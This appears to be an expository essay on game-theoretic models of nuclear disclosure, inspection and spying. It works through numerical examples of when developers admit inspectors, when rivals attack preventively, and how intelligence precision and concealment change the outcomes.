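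Silence is also ambiguous if the developer may have no evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers hold back information whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He argues that investors cannot be sure that a silent manager knows anything, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news.

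Suppose that half the developers at each of the five stages cannot prove how far they have got, perhaps because their records are poor, while proof is still free for the others. Developers with proof now disclose it at stages 1, 2 and 3 but stay silent at stages 4 and 5. The silent group consists of these silent developers and all those without proof, and its average stage is about 3.4. A developer at stage 5 now faces a 69 per cent risk of attack instead of certain attack. A developer at stage 1 without proof faces the same risk, but would face only 20 per cent if it could show the truth.

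*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the related point that unravelling no longer works when the listener is unsure both of the facts and of what the speaker knows about them. A government may not know how far its own scientists have got, especially if they exaggerate their results to please it, so its failure to answer a question about progress is weaker evidence that it has something to hide.

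Unravelling can also fail if proof of progress would change what the rival believes about another hidden trait, such as the leader's recklessness.

### People who are not suspicious enough

The theory assumes that the rival reads silence correctly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game much like the five-stage example. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either show it to the receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

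High numbers were good news for the sender here, so unravelling should start with the highest number. A sender with a 5 should disclose it, then a sender with a 4 should, and so on. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to disclose, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback about their results, so withholding a low number was often a sensible choice.

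A similar mistake would harm a rival in the five-stage example. If the rival assumed that a silent developer was at stage 3, the average, developers at stages 4 and 5 would stay silent, because they would face a 60 per cent risk of attack instead of 80 or 100 per cent. The rival would then underestimate the most advanced programmes, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

It is unclear how far the result applies to governments. Intelligence agencies employ people to be suspicious, and a state that refuses inspectors attracts much more attention than a student who withholds a number. However, feedback corrected the receivers' mistakes, and governments get little of it. A rival may have to decide whether to attack preventively only once in a generation, and if it attacks, it may never learn how long the weapon would have taken.

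### Evidence, costly signals and indices

Evidence is one of several ways to make a claim credible. Much of the literature on international relations is about another, costly signals. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, comments on the same division in accounting. He writes that many studies assume nobody will believe a manager's announcement unless a costly signal accompanies it. His own theory assumes that managers can verify what they announce, and he defends this by noting that they learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets.

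A costly signal works if only one type of sender finds it worth sending. In the best-known example, from a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, talented workers get more education than others to show employers their talent. They can do this because education is easier for them. If it were equally easy for everyone, the others would copy them.

Near and far developers do not differ in this way in their willingness to waste money. Suppose that a developer could burn 3 units in public to show that it was far. A far developer would do so to avoid an attack in which it would lose 6 units, but so would a near one. If they had to burn more than 6, neither would. No amount would deter only the near developer, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a developer burn money.

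To be useful, a signal must make a near developer lose more than a far one. A far developer that hands over its stock of weapons material might lose 2, because it has little to lose, while a near developer might lose 8, because it has to start again. The far developer would accept a loss of 2 to avoid losing 6, but the near developer would rather risk the attack. The rival must still check that the developer has handed over everything, so even this signal relies partly on evidence.

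*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters at home. Both methods suit claims about resolve, because a leader who cares strongly about an issue will sacrifice more for it than one who does not.

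Hand-tying signals are less suitable for claims about progress. A leader could tie her hands by staking her reputation on the statement that her country has no bomb programme. But if she is lying, she is penalised only once the truth is discovered, by which time the country may have the bomb. In the near/far example, the expected penalty would have to exceed 6 to deter a near developer from lying. A government that controls the press can probably expect a much smaller penalty.

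Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's list is incomplete. A signaller bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, and bears tied-hands costs later, only if it breaks its word. Quek adds *instalment costs*, which the signaller bears later even if it keeps its word, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, and *reducible costs*, which it bears at once but can recover by keeping its word. For instance, a developer might deposit money with a third country and get it back if it goes ten years without a weapon.

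Quek then ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. All four could improve credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. If governments react in the same way, most low-cost gestures of goodwill will not reassure a rival. The deposit might do better, although someone would still have to check after ten years that there was no weapon.

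Evidence from an inspection does not have to be costly to be convincing. If the cost of inspection fell from 1 to 0, a near developer still could not pass an inspection. A costly signal loses its value when its cost falls so low that everyone can send it, whereas a lower inspection cost only makes it easier for far developers to open themselves to inspection.

The rival can also look for things that a developer does for reasons other than sending a message. In *Robert Jervis*, a profile of the political scientist, Snyder describes how Jervis distinguished in 1970 between signals, which an actor can send easily, and *indices*. An index is a feature of an actor's behaviour that is hard to fake, either because faking it would take too many resources or because it is so much a part of what the actor is. Snyder treats this distinction as an early version of the one between cheap talk and costly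 signals. However, an index can inform a rival even if nobody meant to send a message.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The Americans had stopped publishing to hide their progress and did not intend the gap as a signal. But an index like this is reliable only while the developer does not know that its rival is watching, or cannot change what the rival sees. A government that had heard of Flyorov's letter could keep publishing a few harmless papers on fission so that its rivals would not notice a gap.

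### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A state that has a weapon can prove it by setting one off. When North Korea announced its first nuclear test in October 2006, other countries could check the claim without sending inspectors. Seismometers abroad recorded the explosion, and the United States confirmed from radioactive debris in air samples that it was nuclear. But the test may have proved less than North Korea wanted. American intelligence put the yield at less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's, and testing a device does not show that a missile can carry it.

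This kind of proof helps an armed state that faces an opportunistic rival. With the numbers used earlier, such a rival attacks if it thinks the probability that the developer is armed is below 0.5. If that probability is 0.3 and developers can't prove they are armed, the rival attacks all of them. If armed developers can test a weapon at little cost, they do so and the rival leaves them alone. It then knows that any developer that has not tested is unarmed and still attacks it, so the overall probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.7.

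A test cannot help a developer that is far from the technology and faces a fearful rival, because the developer needs to prove that it does *not* have something. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. It assumes that a firm that has made the first breakthrough can prove it without giving away the technology, but that a firm that has not made one has no credible way to show this. Kocourek's examples of proof of a breakthrough include a video of a working prototype and SpaceX's rocket launches.

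A firm that can prove its success may not want to. In Kocourek's model, news of a breakthrough discourages a competitor that is still behind, but leads one that has already made a breakthrough to work harder. A firm therefore reveals a breakthrough at once only if the research is so difficult that the competitor is probably far from making one. If the research is easy, it never does. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first. The firms cannot attack each other, so the model leaves out the main danger of being ahead in an arms race.

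To prove that it is not close, a state has to let inspectors check every place where a secret workshop might be. Suppose that a country has ten possible sites, and that it would have a workshop at one of them if it were close. If the country chooses which nine sites the inspectors see, it can show them nine clean ones whether or not it is close. Its rival then learns nothing from the visit, even if the inspectors make no mistakes.

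Milgrom found something similar when he limited how many facts the buyer could take in. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has heard.

It helps if the rival chooses the sites. If it picks four of the ten at random and both types of developer let the inspectors in, four clean results lower its belief that the developer is close from 0.5 to 0.375, just below the attack threshold. But there may be an eleventh site that the rival doesn't know about. Milgrom points out that his result depends on a strong assumption about undisclosed information, namely that the buyer can verify both the product information and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests an alternative in which the number of facts the salesman has is random and impossible to verify, but does not pursue it.

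A state can more easily prove that it is not close to having a weapon if the weapon depends on something that is hard to hide. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually requires large plants or reactors. Inspectors can concentrate on these facilities and account for the material instead of searching every building in the country. They still have to consider whether the state has an undeclared plant, but a plant is harder to hide than a workshop.

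## What follows when a state refuses inspection and its rival relies on spying?

In the near/far example, inspection lowers every developer's payoff by 1, and the rival knows this. If far developers open their facilities, the rival can conclude that a developer that refuses is near. But some governments object to inspections much more than others do, and outsiders can rarely tell how strongly a government objects. A developer may refuse because it is hiding a bomb, or because its leader would lose face by proving that it has nothing to hide. The rival must then rely on its spies, who are sometimes wrong.

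The 2017 model by Jelnov and colleagues describes this situation. The developer knows that the rival is spying on it when it decides whether to build a bomb, so the quality of the spying affects that decision.

### The moves and the payoffs

The game has up to four steps:

1. The developer secretly chooses to build, not to build, or not to build and open its facilities. Only the developer knows how much it would lose by opening them.
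2. If it opens, the rival sees that there is no bomb, and the game ends without an attack.
3. If it stays closed, the rival's spies report "bomb" or "no bomb". The report is right with probability α, whether or not there is a bomb. This *intelligence precision* lies between 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and 1. Both sides know it.
4. The rival attacks or waits.

The developer most prefers to have a bomb and not be attacked, then to have no bomb and not be attacked, then to be attacked without a bomb, and least prefers to build a bomb and lose it in an attack. As stated earlier, the rival most prefers no bomb and no attack, then destroying a real bomb, then mistakenly attacking when there is no bomb, and least prefers leaving a bomb alone.

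A *low-cost* developer would rather open its facilities than suffer an attack, while a *high-cost* developer would rather suffer the attack and so never opens them. The rival knows only the probability β that it faces a high-cost developer.

Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, put these payoffs in a single table. Here it is with invented numbers, the developer's payoff first and c standing for its cost of opening:

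| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds | 1, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| Developer does not build and stays closed | 0.6, 1 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Developer does not build and opens | 0.6 − c, 1 | (no attack) |

In the notation of both papers, w1 is 0.6, r1 is 0.1, w2 is 0.6 and r2 is 0.3. An attack on a developer without a bomb lowers the developer's payoff from 0.6 to 0.1, so a cost below 0.5 counts as low and a cost above 0.5 as high. The rival's attack threshold is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

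### Why both sides are unpredictable

If the rival attacked every closed developer, none would build, and the attacks would be pointless. If it never attacked, they would all build, and it would then want to attack. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose partly at random, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. The rival attacks just often enough that a closed developer does equally well by building or not building, and closed developers build just often enough that the rival does equally well by attacking or waiting.

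If the rival has no spies and attacks with probability q, the developer's expected payoff is 1 − q from building and 0.6 − 0.5q from not building. These are equal at q = 0.8, so the rival attacks four closed developers out of five. The developer builds with probability 0.54, which is the rival's attack threshold.

Suppose the rival has spies and always acts on their report, which is right with probability α. A developer that builds the bomb escapes attack only if the spies miss it, so its expected payoff is 1 − α. A developer that doesn't build gets 0.6 if the spies are right and 0.1 if they are wrong, for an expected payoff of 0.6α + 0.1(1 − α). The two are equal at α = 0.6, so the developer does better by building below that value and by not building above it. In general, the threshold is (1 − r1)/(1 − r1 + w1), where r1 = 0.1 and w1 = 0.6 in this example.

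Below 0.6, every closed developer would build if the rival followed its spies' reports. To deter some of them from building, the rival always attacks after a "bomb" report and sometimes after a "no bomb" report, which Jelnov and colleagues call the aggressive equilibrium. Above 0.6, no closed developer would build if the rival followed its spies' reports, and the rival would then have no reason to believe a "bomb" report. It therefore never attacks after a "no bomb" report and only sometimes attacks after a "bomb" report.

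The aggressive equilibrium exists only if the developer wants the bomb badly enough. Compared with not building, the developer gains 0.4 if it builds a bomb and the rival leaves it alone, and loses 0.1 if the rival destroys the bomb in an attack. If the loss were at least as large as the gain, the rival would be cautious at every level of precision.

### Two levels of precision

When the spies are right 55 per cent of the time (α = 0.55), the rival always attacks after a "bomb" report and attacks with probability y after a "no bomb" report. A developer that builds gets 1 if the spies miss the bomb and the rival then waits, and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.45(1 − y). A developer that does not build gets 0.1 if the spies wrongly report a bomb and an average of 0.6 − 0.5y if they report correctly, so its expected payoff is 0.375 − 0.275y. The two expected payoffs are equal when y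 = 3/7, or about 0.43.

The rival is willing to attack some of the developers its spies have cleared and spare others if the chance that a cleared developer has a bomb is exactly at the threshold. By Bayes' rule, this chance is 0.45x/(0.45x + 0.55(1 − x)) if developers build with probability x. It reaches the threshold at x = 0.59.

At α = 0.8, the rival never attacks after a "no bomb" report and attacks with probability z after a "bomb" report. Building now gives the state an expected payoff of 1 − 0.8z, and not building gives it 0.6 − 0.1z. These are equal at z = 4/7 (about 0.57). If the state has built a bomb with probability x, the chance that a "bomb" report is correct is 0.8x/(0.8x + 0.2(1 − x)), which reaches the rival's threshold for attacking at x = 0.23.

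The table gives the results for a developer that has refused inspection.

| | No spies | α = 0.55 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after a "bomb" report | – | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Attack after a "no bomb" report | – | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer builds | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Rival attacks | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Rival attacks and there is no bomb | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
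| Rival attacks after correctly hearing "no bomb" | – | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer has a bomb and rival waits | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Developer's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Opening pays if it costs less than | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Better spies make the rival more hesitant to attack, even when the spies report a bomb. When spies are right four times in five (α = 0.8), about 23 in 100 closed developers build. The spies correctly report 18 of them but also wrongly report 15 of the other 77, so nearly half of the "bomb" reports are false. If the spies never made a mistake, nobody would build and the rival would never attack, much as Debs and Monteiro found for a visible weapons programme.

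When a rival's intelligence is poor, improving it a little can make the developer more likely to build a bomb. The probability of building rises from 0.54 without spies to 0.64 when the spies' precision, α, is just below 0.6, because the rival becomes less willing to attack a developer that its spies have cleared. The probability drops to 0.44 just above α = 0.6, then falls towards zero as precision improves further. Jelnov and colleagues write in their introduction that more reliable intelligence never makes building more likely, but under their formula it does when α is below 0.6.

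They also point out that the developer itself gains when the rival's intelligence is more accurate, and suggest that it might leak information to improve that intelligence. The developer's payoff does rise from 0.26 to 0.54 as α increases from 0.55 to 0.8. But this gain depends on the rival knowing, before the developer decides whether to build, that its spies will be reliable. Once the developer has built a bomb, it would rather plant a false report than leak accurate information.

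Another odd consequence of the model, of a kind common in games with mixed strategies, is that attacks can become slightly more likely when a mistaken attack would be more damaging to the rival. If the rival's payoff from a mistaken attack falls from 0.3 to 0.1, at α = 0.8 it still attacks after 57 per cent of "bomb" reports, because this rate depends only on the developer's payoffs. But the developer builds with probability 0.27 instead of 0.23, so the overall probability of an attack rises from 0.19 to 0.21. This follows only if the developer knows exactly how reluctant the rival has become and takes full advantage of it, which is a demanding assumption about a government.

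### When a low-cost developer opens its facilities

A low-cost developer gets 0.6 − c by opening, compared with 0.26 by staying closed at α = 0.55 and 0.54 at α = 0.8. It therefore opens only if the cost c is below 0.34 at α = 0.55, or below 0.06 at α = 0.8.

If the low-cost developer's cost is below this limit, the equilibrium is separating, meaning that low-cost developers allow inspections and high-cost ones refuse. The rival can then infer from a refusal that it faces a high-cost developer, but not whether there is a bomb, because high-cost developers build only some of the time. If the cost is above the limit, both types refuse and both may build, which Jelnov and colleagues call a semi-pooling equilibrium. The probability that each type builds can differ between equilibria of this kind, but the overall probability of a bomb is the same in all of them.

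The greatest inspection burden a developer will accept falls towards zero as its rival's intelligence improves, so good enough spying will make it refuse inspectors, however little it minds them. It has less to fear from a well-informed rival, and so less reason to accept inspections to prove its innocence.

As a result, better spying can leave the rival worse off. Suppose 80 developers in 100 have an opening cost of 0.1 and the other 20 have a high one. The figures in the table below are numbers of developers out of 100, rounded.

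| | α = 0.55 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Open their facilities | 80 | 0 |
| Build a bomb | 12 | 23 |
| Suffer an attack | 14 | 19 |
| Suffer an attack without having a bomb | 6 | 9 |
| Keep a bomb | 3 | 12 |

The better-informed rival does worse on every measure, and its expected payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.77. Jelnov and colleagues state that the rival's payoff never falls as precision rises. This holds while low-cost developers keep opening to inspection, or keep refusing, but not at the point where they switch from opening to refusing, which is α = 0.71 in this example. If fewer than about 57% of developers had a low cost, the rival would still be better off at α = 0.8 than at α = 0.55, because it would lose fewer inspections.

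### An attack despite a correct report

Jelnov and colleagues highlight an outcome they call tragic. The developer does not build a bomb, and the rival's spies correctly report that there is none, but the developer refuses inspection, as it would whatever its type, and the rival attacks anyway. They suggest that Iraq in 2003 may have been such a case.

With the payoffs used here, this can happen only if α is below 0.6, because above that the rival never attacks after a "no bomb" report. For low-cost developers to refuse as well, their cost must also be above the limit for opening. At α = 0.55, their cost must be between 0.34 and 0.5.

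Of 1,000 such developers, about 588 build a bomb and 412 do not. The spies correctly clear 227 of the 412, but they also clear 265 of the 588 that did build one, so a developer with a clean report is more likely than not to have a bomb. The rival attacks three in seven of the developers with clean reports, including 97 that have no bomb. Those 97 out of 1,000 give the probability of about 0.10 in the table.

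The rival has reasons to attack even a developer that its spies have correctly cleared. The spies' report is very weak evidence, because they are wrong 45 per cent of the time and most developers build. The rival also can't promise to spare every developer its spies clear, because even more developers would then build. Almost twice as many mistaken attacks, about 185 in 1,000, follow an ordinary false alarm as follow a correct report.

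The same thing can happen with much better spies if the developer is desperate for a bomb. In the paper's own example, α is 0.8, but the developer gets only 0.15 from having no bomb and no attack, and 0.1 from an attack when it has no bomb. High-cost developers then build 82 per cent of the time, and the rival attacks 37.5 per cent of those that its spies correctly clear. Low-cost developers open in this example, so the outcome affects only high-cost ones. (The paper misprints two figures here. Its formulas put the switch at 0.857 and the highest cost at which opening pays at 0.025.)

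### A developer that hopes for an attack

In their 2018 paper, Jelnov and colleagues replace the high-cost developer with a *provocateur*, which wants its rival to attack it when it has no bomb. A provocateur never opens its facilities. The other type of developer, the *deterrer*, wants to avoid attack and loses only the chance of a bomb by opening its facilities. A deterrer therefore either opens them or builds a bomb, so any developer that refuses inspection and has no bomb must be a provocateur.

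If deterrers are content enough without a bomb, they all accept inspection. A refusal then identifies a state as a provocateur, but its rival still has to rely on spies to learn whether that state has built a bomb. The provocateur prefers unreliable spying because it gains both when the rival misses a real bomb and when the rival attacks over one that doesn't exist. In the 2017 model, by contrast, the developer gains from accurate spying.

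Mistaken attacks can occur even with very good spies if deterrers badly want a bomb and provocateurs are rare. In the paper's example, the spies are right 90 per cent of the time and 14 developers in 100 are provocateurs. Of the 86 deterrers, 84 build a bomb and 2 open themselves to inspection. The provocateurs build nothing and wait for the rival to attack them.

The spies correctly clear between 12 and 13 of the provocateurs and wrongly clear between 8 and 9 of the deterrers that have built. Of the developers they clear, 40 per cent therefore have a bomb, which is exactly this rival's attack threshold. It attacks half of them. The probability that it attacks a developer whose innocence its spies have correctly reported is about 0.06. (The paper prints 0.072, but its formulas give 0.063.)

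This result depends on extreme preferences, as the 2017 example does. On a scale where 0 is losing a bomb in an attack and 1 is keeping one, the deterrers value peace without a bomb at only 0.05, so they would accept a very high risk of attack to get one. With α at 0.9, this kind of equilibrium would disappear if they valued peace without a bomb at 0.1 or more.

Provocateurs can also protect deterrers. If provocateurs are common and the spies are reliable enough, the rival becomes cautious, because a report of a bomb may well be a false alarm about a provocateur. All deterrers that badly want a bomb then build one, hoping that the rival will mistake them for provocateurs that have not built one.

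### Concealment that hurts the concealer

A developer that builds secretly will usually try to mislead the rival's spies. Biran and colleagues model this with a technology that works with a probability known to both sides. When it works, the spies' report is no more informative than a coin toss. Only a developer that builds uses it, since one with no bomb wants the spies to report accurately.

Only the rival now knows how precise its intelligence is, while the developer knows how likely each level of precision is. This makes the rival's behaviour simpler. It acts on its spies' advice if they are good, and otherwise either always attacks or always waits, depending on how often developers build.

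In one of the paper's examples, w1 = 0.3, r1 = 0.1, w2 = 0.4 and r2 = 0.2. The rival's precision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The table compares a developer that cannot disrupt the report with one whose technology works half the time. The attack probabilities follow from the paper's formulas.

| | No disruption | Disruption works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer builds | 0.67 | 0.77 |
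| Attack if it has built | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Attack if it has not built | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Closed developer's expected payoff | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Opening pays if it costs less than | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Without disruption, every rival acts on its spies' report. Disruption makes a "no bomb" report much less reassuring, so the rivals with a precision below 0.69, about 37 per cent of them, attack regardless of the report. Attacks become slightly more likely against a developer with a bomb, even though the spies detect it less often, and almost twice as likely against a developer without one. Better concealment therefore lowers the developer's payoff and makes it more willing to admit inspectors.

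Biran and colleagues conclude that the developer would do best to scrap the technology if it could bind itself to do so. Later work casts doubt on whether it could make that commitment. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023), in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, study a game in which only some developers can disrupt the spies' report, and the rival does not know whether it faces one of them. Disruption always works for developers that are capable of it. The developer cannot choose to open itself to inspection, and both sides know how precise the intelligence is.

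This example uses the earlier payoffs, with w1 and w2 at 0.6, r1 at 0.1 and r2 at 0.3, and spies that are right 90 per cent of the time. If the rival thinks there is less than a 19 per cent chance that the developer can disrupt the spies' report, a developer that can do so gets 0.76 and one that can't gets 0.58. If the rival thinks the chance is higher, it attacks more often after a "bomb" report, and both types of developer get 0.56. The rival's payoff also falls, from 0.89 when it is sure there is no disruption to 0.81, because it attacks more innocent developers.

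A developer gains from secretly having the technology but loses if its rival suspects that it does. It would like to promise that it has given the technology up, but if the rival believed the promise, the developer would want to break it. Ma and colleagues therefore do not consider such a promise credible. The 2019 model's result is best read as a warning about a reputation for concealment, because the rival in that model always knows how well the developer can conceal.

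### Spies whose quality is secret

Keeping the rival's precision secret also changes who gains from good intelligence. In the example without disruption, the developer's expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.6α, which is close to 0.4 if the rival's spies are hardly better than a coin toss and close to 0.1 if they are almost perfect. A developer that knew the spies were excellent would seldom build, but one that doesn't know builds as often as it would against an average rival, so excellent spies catch it more often.

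Ma and Biran (2023), in *Attacking a nuclear facility*, confirm that a developer does not necessarily gain from its rival having better intelligence when the rival keeps the precision of that intelligence secret. They also find that both sides behave less aggressively when the developer believes the intelligence is more precise. A rival with good spies therefore has a reason to tell the developer about their quality. But a rival with poor spies would also like the developer to think they are good, so the claim alone is not credible. To be believed, the rival would have to show something that only good spies could have found, which might expose them.

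### How much depends on the assumptions

The rival in these models receives one report and decides once, but a real rival can often wait and gather more reports. If it had seven independent reports, each right 55 per cent of the time, and followed the majority, it would be right 61 per cent of the time. With the original payoffs, that accuracy is just enough to move the rival from the aggressive equilibrium to the cautious one. But spies who depend on the same defector tend to make the same mistakes, so seven reports may be little more accurate than one. The developer may also finish its bomb while the rival waits for more reports.

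In these models, intelligence also has a fixed error rate, as Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, analysts may lean towards the answer their government expects, in which case false alarms and missed bombs will not be equally common. The government also may not know how precise its intelligence is.

Inspection, by contrast, never fails in the 2017 model, so a developer cannot open its facilities and keep a bomb hidden. At α = 0.55, a developer with an opening cost of 0.1 gets 0.5 if it builds nothing and opens, and only 0.26 if it refuses. Suppose that it could also hide a bomb and admit inspectors at the same cost, and that the rival trusted their verdict. If inspectors missed a hidden bomb more than 60 per cent of the time, the developer would do better to build one and let them in, so opening its facilities would no longer prove that it had no bomb.

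The result depends most on the assumption that some developers would rather suffer an attack than admit inspectors. Suppose that α is 0.8 and every developer has an opening cost of 0.1. In one equilibrium they all open, because the rival would take any refusal as proof of a bomb and attack. Now suppose that one developer in 1,000 has a high cost and refuses no matter what. The rival can then no longer treat a refusal as proof of a bomb. If it attacked every developer that refused, the high-cost ones would never build, and it would have no reason to attack them. The rival must therefore hold back often enough that a developer gets 0.54 by refusing. A low-cost developer gets only 0.5 by opening, so it refuses too, and the equilibrium in which everybody opens no longer exists.

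No real government could calculate finely enough for one proud regime in 1,000 to change how it treats all the others. But the example shows why the rival must be almost certain that only guilty states refuse before it can treat every refusal as proof of guilt. Whether such proud regimes exist depends partly on what an attack would do to them. Jelnov and colleagues have in mind limited strikes on weapons facilities, such as the Israeli attack on Osirak, in which they say 11 people died. A leader might prefer such a strike to public humiliation, but few would if they expected the attack to bring down their government.

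A rival may also be able to persuade a reluctant developer to accept inspection by offering a reward. In the unfinished 2016 draft by Jelnov and colleagues, the rival demands inspection only after its spies report that the developer is near to a bomb, and it can offer a reward for agreeing. Suppose that, without a reward, developers near to a bomb would refuse inspection even under threat of attack, but those far from one would accept. If the reward needed to persuade the near developers is worth it to the rival, the rival offers it, both types accept and there is no attack. Otherwise, the rival offers nothing, the far developers accept and it attacks the near ones. If even far developers would refuse without a reward, the rewards needed are too large and the rival is confident enough in the report, it attacks both types, including any far developers that its spies have wrongly reported as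 near. Accepting inspection in this draft protects even a near developer from attack, so the arrangement is closer to a disarmament agreement than to an inspection.

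## Can inspection cause more arming?

The rival in the intelligence models attacks out of fear, so a developer can protect itself by showing that it has no bomb. But if the rival is opportunistic, an inspection that finds no bomb gives it a reason to attack immediately. A developer that expects such a rival to find out whether it is armed may therefore decide to arm.

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2008 model, inspections under some conditions lead every developer to try to build weapons, although some would not try if the rival were left in doubt. The model's inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, so the result does not depend on flaws in the inspections.

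### The moves and the players

The rival is a big power that already has advanced weapons. The developer is a small power that starts with none.

1. The rival privately learns how much it would gain from an attack. The developer privately learns whether it is *normal* or *crazy*.
2. The rival can send the developer a message, which is cheap talk.
3. The developer secretly decides whether to invest in weapons. If it invests, it then learns whether the investment has succeeded.
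4. The developer admits or refuses inspectors, who announce whether it is armed.
5. The rival attacks or waits.

A "crazy" developer is rational but values weapons for more than self-defence, and might, for instance, share them with terrorists. Inspectors can check whether a developer has weapons, but not whether it is crazy.

The payoffs below use invented numbers and list the rival's first. The rival gains *a* from an attack, not counting any damage from the developer's weapons.

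| | Developer is armed | Developer is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | a − 1, −1 | a, −2 |
| Rival waits, developer is normal | −0.2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rival waits, developer is crazy | −1.2, more than 0 | 0, 0 |

The value of a is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, and one developer in 20 is crazy. Investment succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs the developer 0.344. Because weapons reduce the developer's loss in an attack from 2 to 1, Baliga and Sjöström would divide this cost by 0.8 × 1 to get a *normalised cost* of 0.43.

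*Doves* have a negative a and make up half of all rivals. If a rival knows only that a developer is armed, it loses 0.25 on average by leaving the developer alone (0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.2). Attacking gives it a − 1, which is better if a is above 0.75. These rivals are *hawks*, about 31 per cent of the total. The remaining 19 per cent are *opportunists*, who would attack an unarmed developer but not an armed one.

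### Why everyone builds under full disclosure

Suppose that armed developers admit inspectors and unarmed ones refuse. A refusal then signals weakness, although a fearful rival would take it as a sign of strength. Only a hawkish rival attacks an armed developer, but any rival except a dove attacks an unarmed one, so the probability of an attack is 0.31 for armed developers and 0.5 for unarmed ones.

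A normal developer that doesn't invest loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 on average. One that invests pays 0.344, then loses 0.3125 on average if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Its expected loss is 0.344 + 0.8 × 0.3125 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.79, so it invests. Crazy developers have even more reason to invest, so all developers do, and 80 per cent end up armed. The probability of an attack is 0.8 × 0.3125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35.

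Normal developers would not all abstain and leave weapons to the crazy ones. If they did, the rival would assume that any armed developer was crazy and attack it with probability 0.55. A normal developer would then lose 0.98 by investing and 1 by abstaining, so it would invest. This holds as long as the normalised cost is below 0.45.

Above that limit, Baliga and Sjöström say, the developer will not try to arm even if it can hide nothing, and the conventional case for inspections is correct. With these numbers, though, there is also an equilibrium in which every developer invests as long as the cost is below about 0.69, because displaying weapons alarms the rival less when it expects every developer to have tried to get them.

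### Why an armed developer may hide its weapons

Unravelling need not expose unarmed developers if the rival takes a display of weapons as a sign that the developer is crazy. An armed developer may then keep its weapons hidden even from an opportunist, to whom it would otherwise seem to have good reason to show them.

Suppose that no developer admits inspectors and that the rival attacks 43 per cent of the time. If an armed developer then shows inspectors its weapons and the rival concludes that the developer is crazy, the probability of an attack rises to 55 per cent. If an unarmed developer admits inspectors, the probability rises to 50 per cent, so armed and unarmed developers both do better to refuse inspection.

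The rival has some reason to be suspicious. A developer gains from a display only if it prevents an attack, and a crazy developer gains more than a normal one from being left in peace with its weapons, so it is more likely to take the risk. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this reasoning satisfies a standard test in game theory for beliefs about unexpected moves.

A display raises the risk of attack only if it changes the rival's mind a great deal. In the ambiguity equilibrium worked out below, one armed developer in ten is crazy, and with these numbers the rival would have to put the chance of craziness above 52 per cent after seeing a display. A government that had watched a leader for years might not revise its opinion of him that much on seeing a weapon it already half expected. Full disclosure is also still an equilibrium, and in it a display leaves the chance of craziness at 5 per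 cent. Whether developers hide their weapons therefore depends on what the rival infers from a display.

Silence also requires that the rival lose more by leaving a crazy developer armed (1.2 here) than it would suffer from that developer's weapons in an attack (1). Otherwise, weapons would make every rival less willing to attack, whatever it believed about the leader, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

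### How doubt reduces arming

Weapons that the rival can see deter opportunists and reduce the developer's loss if an attack comes anyway. Hidden weapons only reduce the loss, because the rival cannot tell who has them. Ambiguity therefore makes weapons less valuable to a normal developer, though it also helps protect unarmed ones.

A normal developer that intends to refuse inspection gives up 0.344 by investing, in return for an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 1 if it is attacked. Investing is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above the normalised cost, 0.43 (0.344 divided by 0.8). If the probability were higher, every developer would invest, which would deter many rivals. If it were lower, no normal developer would invest and more rivals would attack. The equilibrium probability is therefore 0.43.

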